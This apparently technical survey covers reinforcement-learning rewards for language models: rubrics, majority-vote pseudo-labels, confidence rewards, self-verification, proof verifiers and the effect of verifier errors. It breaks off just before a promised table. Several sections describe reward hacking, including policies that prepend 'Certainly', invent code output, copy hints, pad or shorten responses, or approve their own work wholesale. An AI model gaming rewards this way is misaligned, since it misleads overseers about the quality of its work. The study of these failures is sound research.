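Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, explain this by comparing a rubric reward to recall, since it measures how much of the desired content is present and ignores the rest of the response. When they trained a model on medical rubrics, recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. Responses became nearly four times as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one for correctness and one for necessity, raised the preference rate to only 4.3%, because two more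 yes/no items carry little weight in a long list.

Their own reward, FORK, is the F1 score of precision and recall, which weights the two equally. FORK splits the response into sentences and gives each criterion one unit of credit, shared among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point earns nothing extra. A sentence counts toward precision if it has enough credit and a judge considers it correct. With this reward, recall reached 32.5%, precision rose to 53.2%, and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's responses 68.0% of the time.

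A much simpler reward came close on that last measure. A judge compared each response with the original model's, considering coverage, correctness and necessity, and the resulting policy won 65.4% of the time. But its recall was only 27.5%, so the explicit list still helped the model include what the question called for. In both cases the judge assessed correctness without looking anything up.

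## Training a model on its own verdicts

If the policy supplies its own rewards, training needs no second model and sometimes no reference answers. The policy writes the responses, and GRPO compares them using a score computed from the same policy, with no outside information entering the loop.

When a model is trained in a closed loop on its own scores, each update can change both its responses and how it scores them. A mistake that earns reward therefore becomes more common and may then earn reward more often. A separate judge with fixed parameters, by contrast, has the same weaknesses throughout training. The model's score can come from how often its answers agree, from the probabilities it gives to words, or from an explicit verdict, which a self-verification prompt or a checklist can elicit.

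### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model samples K responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the reference answer. In the notation of *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pseudo-label and the reward are

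$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{a}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k = a], \qquad r_k = \mathbb{1}[a_k = \hat{y}]$$

where a_k is the final answer of the k-th response.

Suppose six of ten responses end in the same wrong answer and four in the right one. The wrong responses get a reward of 1 and the right ones get 0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so GRPO gives each wrong response an advantage of +0.82 and each right one −1.22. The wrong answer will probably have a larger majority next time. Once all ten responses agree on it, every advantage is zero, so the question provides no signal to correct the mistake.

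The same process helps when the right answer is the most common one, even if the model gives it only 30% of the time. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report results for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. TTRL raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 and from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024. A majority vote over 16 responses from the untrained model scored 65.0% on MATH-500 and 19.2% on AIME 2024. A single response from the trained model was therefore more accurate than the untrained model's vote on MATH-500 but less accurate on AIME 2024.

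Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. Qwen-3-4B scored 0.0% on AIME 2024 before TTRL and 36.4% after it. The training run was short, so the model probably knew how to solve some of the problems already, but failed to finish within the limit of 2,560 tokens or to give its answer in the expected form.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all rewards of this kind make the answers a model already favors more likely, which raises accuracy if those answers tend to be right and lowers it otherwise. In their experiments, accuracy first rose and then collapsed with every such method, and when it collapsed depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, even when the initial majority answers were all wrong. That makes TTRL safer for adapting a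 model to a particular test than for long training on large datasets.

TTRL can make a model worse on individual questions, even when the test is small. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that after training on AMC, another mathematics competition, the model no longer solved some problems that the majority had answered correctly at the start. The paper attributes this to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

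The format of the question also matters. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026), TTRL improved accuracy on open-ended AMC problems, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers turned the same problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. Wrong answers to an open-ended question tend to differ from one another. Suppose two of ten responses are right, three share a wrong answer, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. TTRL wrongly rewards the three and wrongly gives the two nothing, but it correctly gives the other five nothing, so five of the ten rewards are correct. With four options, the eight wrong responses are split among only three wrong answers. If five of them give the same one, only three of the ten rewards are correct.

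### Giving confirmed answers extra votes

Liao and colleagues' own method, T³RL, keeps the vote but adds evidence from running code. It scores a group of responses in four steps:

1. The policy samples 64 responses to a question.
2. A verifier model reads each response and writes a short Python program to work out the answer.
3. An interpreter runs the program, and the verifier confirms the response if the program's output matches its final answer.
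4. Each unconfirmed response casts one vote and each confirmed response casts ω votes. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

If v_i is 1 for a confirmed response and 0 for any other, the new pseudo-label is

$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i = a], \qquad w_i = (1 - v_i) + v_i\,\omega$$

and every response that ends in ỹ gets a reward of 1, whether or not the verifier confirmed it.

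If the verifier confirms all four right responses of the ten and, by mistake, one of the six wrong ones, the right answer gets 4ω votes and the wrong one gets 5 + ω. The right answer therefore wins if ω > 5/3. At ω = 5, the value that worked best, it wins by 20 votes to 10. The advantages then reverse, to +1.22 for each right response and −0.82 for each wrong one.

Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 when trained with T³RL and 15.8% with TTRL. On MATH-500, it scored 74.6% with T³RL and 73.0% with TTRL. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the five-point difference is one and a half more problems solved on average. But T³RL did better than TTRL on all 15 combinations of model and test that Liao and colleagues compared.

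A separate model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-1.5B, checked the responses in those runs, so the policy was not trained entirely on its own verdicts. The researchers also let the policy write the checking code itself. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Policy | TTRL | T³RL, policy writes the checks | T³RL, separate model writes the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
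| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 36.4% | 39.8% | 40.0% |

Two of the policies did almost as well when they checked their own work as when another model checked it, but the mathematics model lost most of its gain. The separate checker solved only 1.7% of the AIME problems itself, so its advantage probably came from writing better code. Running the code also helped the mathematics model, which reached 20.8% when the checker had an interpreter and 18.3% when it didn't.

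The checks were unreliable. On the mathematics model's responses, the verifier was right 73.2% of the time. It confirmed 51.5% of the correct responses, but only a quarter of the responses it confirmed were correct. These figures imply that it also confirmed about 23% of the wrong ones. At ω = 5, a correct response counted as about 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one as about 1.9, which was enough for the correct answer to overcome a wrong answer's lead of roughly three to two, but not a larger one. Counting only confirmed responses worked less well than using a moderate weight, because it discards many correct responses and bases the result on fewer votes.

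Code can also confirm a faulty solution if the verifier copies from that solution when writing the code. The verifier's prompt contains instructions to recompute the answer from the problem and not to assume that the solution is correct, but a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters often ignored them. In one case it repeated the solution's reasoning in comments and then wrote `print(1)`, where 1 was the answer it was supposed to check, so the output matched. With this verifier and a policy of the same size, T³RL scored 32.0% on MATH-500, below TTRL's 34.6%. A more capable verifier could still confirm a wrong answer by taking a wrong equation from the solution and solving it correctly.

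*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing answers by the policy's self-verification with choosing them by majority vote. Self-verification was up to about five percentage points more accurate when the vote was badly split, but gave no improvement when the majority was large. The system therefore uses self-verification only when the vote is split, and skips the question if no candidate answer passes. When the vote is nearly unanimous, it uses the majority answers as labels to train the model as a verifier. Accuracy averaged 9.8 points higher than with TTRL. But when the vote is unanimous and wrong, the system still accepts the answer and also trains the model to approve it.

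All these methods need answers that a program can count. Two good biographies of the same person never match word for word, so a program can't find a majority answer. T³RL's one test outside mathematics used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The verifier translated each solution into logical constraints, and a solver checked them. T³RL raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while TTRL lowered it to 48.6%. These puzzles also have exact answers, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on long factual answers or advice.

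### Rewarding confidence

A model's own probabilities can supply a reward without any vote. Intuitor, a method from 2025, uses self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from a uniform guess:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, π_θ(· | x, y_<t) gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the divergence between U and the prediction is 0 for a prediction of 50% and 50%, 0.51 for 90% and 10%, and 1.61 for 99% and 1%.

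The formula contains no term for correctness. It works as a reward only to the extent that the model is more confident when it is right, and training weakens that correlation by rewarding confidence directly. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in which self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell to zero.

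In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), policies trained on several confidence rewards learned to score higher by writing shorter responses, which were rated as more certain however hard the problem was. The average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while with ordinary GRPO it stayed at about 5,300. The confidence rewards also made responses much more repetitive, which makes sense because a model can easily predict a phrase it has just written. The paper concludes that these rewards are useful early in training but can't sustain it.

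The results here also depend heavily on the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested self-certainty and majority voting as rewards on several models and subjects. Only models specialized in mathematics were even partly robust. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on science questions, collapsed with both rewards.

### Using probabilities with a reference answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) keeps the reference answer and uses the policy's probabilities only to compare answers with it. If the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, the reference answer is "No", and the policy answers "Quantum physics is not deterministic", an exact match fails. But the reasoning that leads to one answer could just as well lead to the other, and the policy's probabilities reflect this.

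The Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) samples M solutions s₁ to s_M to a question q, where a solution is the reasoning without the final answer. For a generated answer a and a reference answer a*, the reward is

$$R(a,a^*) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a \mid s_j,q)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid s_j,q)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a \mid s_j,q)}$$

This is the average probability of the reference answer across the solutions, with more weight on solutions that are likely to lead to a.

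One of the paper's example problems is to count the positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 that end in 3. The reference answer is 14. The table shows the reward for three possible answers, calculated using three solutions with invented probabilities.

| | Probability of 14 | Probability of 13 | Probability of 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After solution 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| After solution 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
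| After solution 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **CER of the answer** | **0.74** | **0.45** | **0.10** |

For the answer 13, the numerator is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.245 and the denominator is 0.55. In the paper's real example, with 16 solutions, the rewards were 0.752 for the answer 14, 0.313 for 13 and 0.00004 for 94.

The answer 13 probably scores well because a solution that miscounts by one could easily have ended in 14. Xiao and colleagues attribute the score to 13 being numerically close to 14, but the formula doesn't compare numbers. The partial credit reflects how often the same reasoning leads to both answers, so an undecided policy that would say "yes" or "no" after the same reasoning would also earn credit for the wrong one.

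The average CER over all the answers the policy might give equals the probability of an exact match. CER therefore redistributes the reward among responses without raising the total. A policy can't increase its average reward just by becoming more confident in wrong answers. If no sampled solution makes the reference answer at all likely, every reward is close to zero.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 50,000 university questions from subjects such as physics and finance. Over six tests, the model averaged 48.7% with CER, 47.7% with general-verifier (the small model for comparing answers) and 47.6% with rules. Using the average of the CER and rule-based rewards gave 49.0%. When they trained the model on mathematics instead, it averaged 47.6% with CER and 47.7% with rules. These differences are small, and training took 67.4 hours with CER, compared with 54.7 with rules. The two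 tests outside mathematics were multiple-choice, so they don't directly show whether the model writes better free-form answers.

### When the policy judges its own responses

Votes and CER both compare short final answers. A policy that gives explicit verdicts can score other kinds of response, including those judged against a checklist. In Soft-SVeRL, Dash and colleagues had Command R7B write responses to instructions and then judge them by answering each yes/no question on a checklist. When they first trained it without safeguards, its score on IFEval, which a program computes, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, because the model drifted toward answering yes to nearly every question about nearly every response.

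The judge and the policy share the same parameters, θ, which gives training two ways to raise the expected reward:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R_\theta(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely, as in ordinary training. The second term raises the scores of responses the policy already writes. With a fixed judge, the second term is zero because the scores don't depend on θ. Even if the algorithm treats each score as a constant, an update meant to change the responses also changes the parameters that produce the next verdicts.

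Dash and colleagues point out that the shared parameters cause another problem. The responses that are easiest for the policy to write are often the ones it judges most overconfidently, so good accuracy on a stored test set is not enough.

Dash and colleagues added several safeguards:

- **Repeated votes.** The model answers each checklist question several times, and an item passes only if at least 75% of the answers are yes.
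- **Labeled examples.** The model also trains as a judge on a stored set of responses with known yes/no labels.
- **Replayed examples.** It trains on its own recent responses too, using its votes as labels. An item counts as a yes at 75% or more and as a no at 37.5% or less. With eight votes, that means six or more yeses for a yes and three or fewer for a no, and the method discards the rest.
- **A penalty for yes votes.** If a response fails at least one item, training lowers the probability of every yes vote it received.

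The penalty can hit correct yes votes as well, since a response that fails one requirement may meet the others. It leaves out responses that pass every item, to avoid discouraging approval of good work. The full objective is

$$J = J_{gen} + \lambda_v J_{ver} - \lambda_p J_{part}$$

where J_gen rewards good responses, J_ver rewards verdicts that match the labels, and J_part is the rate of yes votes on failing responses. The weights λ_v and λ_p set the strength of the last two. The table shows IFEval scores after 100 steps.

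| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Labeled examples, three votes, λ_p = 0.5 | 74.77% |
| The same with λ_p = 0.1 | 75.56% |
| With replayed examples, three votes | 76.27% |
| With replayed examples, eight votes | 77.02% |

The best version gained 3.1 points, while training with a separate, larger judge gained more than 10, though over 500 steps. The unprotected run took until step 400 to fall to 55.1%, so 100 steps are too few to show that the safeguards prevent a collapse rather than delay it. The stable version is also no longer a closed loop, because the labeled examples come from outside the model.

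Correctness labels can remove a model's incentive to approve every solution. Chen and colleagues trained models to judge their own solutions and scored the verdicts against reference answers. Each batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that approved everything would have earned only half the possible reward. They also alternated phases of judging and solving, and the resulting models solved more problems than models trained only to solve.

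He et al. are more optimistic about self-verification than the Soft-SVeRL results suggest. They report early evidence that it can keep improving a model without the collapse they saw when rewards came from votes or confidence. But they studied tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, which is not true of every checklist question.

### Grading the criticisms as well as the score

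Mathematical proofs are harder to score than final answers, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through invalid steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained a verifier first and used it to teach the proof writer to assess its own work.

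They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if generally sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds, and predicts the mathematicians' score. If that score is s and the prediction is s′, the verifier earns

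$$R_{format}\times R_{score}, \qquad R_{score} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends only on the score. A verifier can give a bad proof the correct score of 0, list flaws that don't exist, and still earn full reward. That makes its criticism useless to a model trying to repair the proof. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed flaws are real and justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, became a third factor:

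$$R_V = R_{format}\times R_{score}\times R_{meta}$$

The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before. The meta-verifier also supplied the training reward, so part of the gain could come from analyses that score higher without being more accurate.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. They trained a proof verifier with GRPO in two ways and compared its verdicts with those of mathematicians on 94 proofs kept out of training. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the verifier rejected 67.3% of the bad proofs. When the reward also depended on how a language model judged the verifier's written analysis against a mathematician's, the verifier rejected 72.1%. It accepted about the same share of good proofs in both cases. Having a mathematician's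 analysis for comparison makes the grading model's task much easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

With the verifier in place, Shao and colleagues trained the proof writer. Its response consists of a proof Y and an analysis Z of that proof, with a score s′ that it assigns to itself. The verifier gives the proof a score s, and the reward is

$$R = R_{format}\times\big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big), \qquad R_Y = s, \qquad R_Z = \big(1-|s'-s|\big)\times R_{meta}(Z)$$

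The table works out some cases, assuming the correct format.

| Proof and self-assessment | s | s′ | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, and the analysis calls it complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gap, which the analysis reports | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Minor gap, but the analysis calls the proof complete | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Fatal flaw, which the analysis reports | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
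| Fatal flaw, but the analysis calls the proof complete | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

When the verifier's score s is correct, admitting a flaw always earns more than hiding it, and repairing the flaw earns more still. But if the verifier misses a minor gap and gives the proof a 1, a policy that reports the gap earns at most 0.88, while one that calls the proof complete can earn 1. The reward therefore encourages honesty only about flaws that the verifier can find.

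The verifier and the proof writer also share much of their training. The proof writer starts from the verifier's parameters, and in later rounds the verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. As the proofs improve, their errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labels to keep finding them.

At first, mathematicians supplied those labels with the help of several verifier analyses per proof. In the last two rounds, the models labeled proofs without them. The verifier analyzed each proof n times, and whenever an analysis reported a flaw, a majority of m further checks decided whether the flaw was real. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score were upheld, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof got a 1. Other proofs were sent to mathematicians or discarded. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert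 judgments, but give no figure. If all n analyses miss the flaws in a proof, it gets a 1, and training on that label reinforces the verifier's mistake.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human scored 90. Mathematicians graded its solutions to both. These results used a large search, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. The grades show that the whole system works, but Shao and colleagues report no run without the self-assessment term, so it is unclear how much that term contributed.

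### Accepting a proof only if every check passes

DeepSeek's search stops early when a proof passes all 64 checks. Kong and colleagues measured how this kind of rule affects a verifier's errors. Their verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check.

| | One check | All eight must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Good proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| Bad proofs rejected | 77.0% | 85.0% |

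If the checks were independent and all proofs equally hard to judge, a good proof would pass all eight only 19% of the time, and a bad one would almost never pass. In fact, most good proofs passed, and so did 15% of the bad ones. The verifier evidently repeats most of its verdicts when it rechecks a proof, which explains why the rule rejects so few good proofs.

The gain is most useful when good proofs are rare. If one proof in ten is good, about 28% of the proofs that pass a single check are good. Requiring a proof to pass all eight checks raises this to 37%, so most of the accepted proofs would still be bad.

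Kong and colleagues used the rule to grade a benchmark and did not train a policy on it. Using it as a reward would require eight verdicts for every response. The rule tends to counter the most common error they found, which is that many models accept proofs too easily. GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied several of the rewards and checklist verdicts in earlier experiments, accepted 95.2% of the good proofs in their full test but rejected only 38.7% of the bad ones.

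## What verifier errors do to learning

Every verifier described so far makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi's survey concludes that the harm to learning depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can learn to cause the errors.

### When errors don't depend on what the response says

Suppose a verifier accepts good responses at a rate TPR (the true positive rate) and bad ones at a rate FPR (the false positive rate), whatever else the responses contain. If a share *a* of the policy's responses is good, its expected reward is

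$$\mathbb{E}[r] = a\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,a$$

If a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, a policy that is right 10% of the time earns an average reward of 0.135, and one that is right 60% of the time earns 0.56. Neither reward equals the policy's accuracy, but the more accurate policy still earns more, as it does whenever TPR exceeds FPR.

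In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how verifier errors affect GRPO. On average, the advantage of a good response exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ, where J is the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In their idealized model, accuracy climbs toward 100% if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and falls toward zero if J is negative. As long as J is positive, verifier errors change only how fast accuracy climbs. With an exact verifier, the language model's error rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t if the verifier rejects some good responses.

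Gupta and Joshi then trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But training runs are finite, and at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

Noise can also lower the final accuracy of training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves this for GRPO training that penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference copy. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the policy settles closer to where it started.

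Some models tolerate noise much better than others. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that earlier analyses treat errors as independent. In practice, a checker that can't read a certain format may reject every correct response in a group. GRPO then learns nothing from the group, but it isn't pushed in the wrong direction. Isolated errors can do more damage because they create differences in groups that should have none. In one experiment in the survey, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than two.

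### Why rare success spoils an acceptance

The chance that an accepted response is good depends on how often the policy succeeds:

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-a)}$$

The table uses the same verifier as before, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05.

| Share of responses that are good | Average reward | Share of accepted responses that are good |
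|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.475 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.135 | 67% |
| 1% | 0.059 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.051 | 2% |

At a success rate of 1%, about 33% of groups of eight contain a wrong response that the verifier accepts, but only 7% contain a correct one that it accepts. Most groups that provide any training signal therefore reinforce a mistake. The reinforcement is also strong. If the verifier accepts one wrong response and rejects the other seven, the wrong one gets an advantage of +2.65.

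A model can still learn when the verifier accepts some wrong responses, because random mistakes differ from one another and their effects mostly cancel out, while the rewards for correct responses add up. This stops working if the accepted mistakes have something in common.

### Correcting rewards with estimated error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, simple arithmetic removes the bias. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the reward r with

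$$\hat r = \frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the example, an acceptance becomes 1.12 and a rejection becomes −0.06. Good responses then average exactly 1 and bad ones exactly 0.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant shift or scale. The researchers therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that exact rewards would have had, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. Under Dr. GRPO, using one pair of error rates for every prompt multiplies all the advantages by 1/J, here 1.18. This strengthens the reward relative to the drift penalty but gives the policy no new information about which responses are good.

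To estimate the rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems, made half of the known answers wrong, and counted the reward model's errors. On GSM8K, the correction to Dr. GRPO helped in all four combinations of policy and reward model. Llama-3.2-1B gained the most, rising from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, the two policies gained 1.5 and 0.1 points.

The method assumes that J is positive and that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. The estimated rates must also hold for the policy's own responses throughout training, but a verifier may detect an altered number more easily than a real mistake. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) object in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* that the false positive rate rises as a policy learns to satisfy an incomplete check, so estimates made before training become unreliable.

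### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Suppose the verifier accepts every response that opens with a certain phrase. Responses with the phrase earn a reward of 1, while responses without it earn 0.56 on average if 60% of them are correct. Even if all of them were correct, they would average only 0.90, so training moves the policy toward the phrase. Correcting the rewards for the verifier's average error rates would widen the gap from 0.44 to 0.52, because responses with the phrase would then earn 1.12 and those without it 0.60.

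In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random verifier errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on anything else about the response. To compare the two kinds, they added errors to an exact verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B.

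| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips some rewards at random | Slower learning, usually with a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with a similar final level |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

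Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving at arithmetic.

False positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted roughly right answers, it was accepting nearly every response by about step 50, so almost all rewards were 1 and GRPO had little left to learn from. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with the exact verifier. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of an otherwise normal solution, and final accuracy was 64.3%. With "python", it wrote code and made up the output, and final accuracy was 0.6%.

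To predict which of these happens, Egashira and colleagues average the advantages that an exact verifier would give to the responses containing a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{\sum_{y \text{ contains } t} A^*(y)}{N_t}$$

where N_t is the number of responses containing the trigger and A* is the advantage computed from exact rewards. If C(t) is positive, responses with the trigger tend to be better than average, and rewarding them usually leads to a plateau. If it is negative and the trigger is common at the start, accuracy collapses. A rare trigger with a negative C(t) tends to disappear before the policy can exploit it.

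### Why accuracy on stored responses is a poor guide

Developers usually test a verifier on a fixed set of responses. If the verifier accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, and only one of 10,000 test responses contains it, the error hardly affects the measured accuracy. But training rewards the model for using the phrase, so the phrase may be in every response by the end of training.

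Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts roughly right answers and halved its range of accepted errors, allowing them only above or only below the true answer. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training against it led to worse results, apparently because it taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

A verifier's error rates can also change when a stronger model writes the responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. They caution that nobody has directly measured how much tests on stored responses understate the errors a model can exploit during reinforcement learning.

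Low accuracy on stored responses can still warn that a verifier will produce a poor policy, but high accuracy does not guarantee a good one. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models against different judges using medical, legal and financial rubrics. They measured each judge's agreement with three frontier models, which also scored the trained policies. On hard medical prompts, the judge LFM2 24B had an F1 agreement of 0.54 and produced poor policies. Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B had agreements of 0.83 and 0.76, but the policies trained with them scored the same, 0.34. Qwen3 8B also had an agreement of about 0.76, yet policies trained with it as the judge were worse than before training.

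The same experiments give a reason not to pay for the most accurate judge by default. Grading with Gemma 4 26B cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models, and the policies trained with it scored on average only one point below the best in each setting. However, the researchers chose this judge after seeing the training results.

A more targeted test before training might predict more. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) degraded an exact verifier in seven ways and measured each version on generated examples with precisely controlled contents. The direction of the errors, together with a measure of selection error, predicted which of four patterns training would follow. The test required an exact verifier for comparison, which most difficult tasks lack.

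### How audits with true labels correct the drift

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, called hacks. If p is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks, the share of all responses that are correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 70% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 45%, the average reward goes up, but the share of correct responses falls from 49% to 44%.

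Hacks and correct responses earn the same reward, so their relative growth depends on how the policy's parameters connect them. If z is the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct responses, its rate of change in idealized training is

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here s̄_G, s̄_H and s̄_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected responses, the parameter changes that raise each one fastest. The first term, leakage, is positive if the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct ones. The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative and grows with the share of hacks, so hacking can reinforce itself. If leakage is negative enough to outweigh hack bias, the share of hacks shrinks.

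In the simplest case, there is one hack and one correct response, each with its own parameter. The right-hand side is then (1 − p) times the difference between their probabilities, hack minus correct response. The more common response becomes even more common relative to the other, because it is sampled and reinforced more often.

The ordinary training record of prompts, responses, rewards and updates can't reveal this drift, because it could be identical whether every accepted response is correct or half are hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only this record can be guaranteed to detect hacks, and no correction based on it can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses. A monitor that knows more about the task could still detect hacks.

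The researchers tested the theory with a digit-replacement task. A prompt might give the input 122112 and the rules that 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, so the correct output is 211212212112. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Every prompt also contains a hint with the right last two digits but at least one error elsewhere, so copying the hint is a hack. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses.

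An audit reveals the true label of an accepted response. The researchers used audits to estimate h, the gradient of the probability of hacks, and removed the part that would change the overall acceptance rate:

$$v = \hat h - \frac{\hat g^\top \hat h}{\lVert\hat g\rVert^2}\,\hat g$$

where g is the gradient of the acceptance rate and the hats mark estimates. After each GRPO update, they moved the parameters a set distance against v. They call this projected audit correction. The table shows averages over five runs on test prompts.

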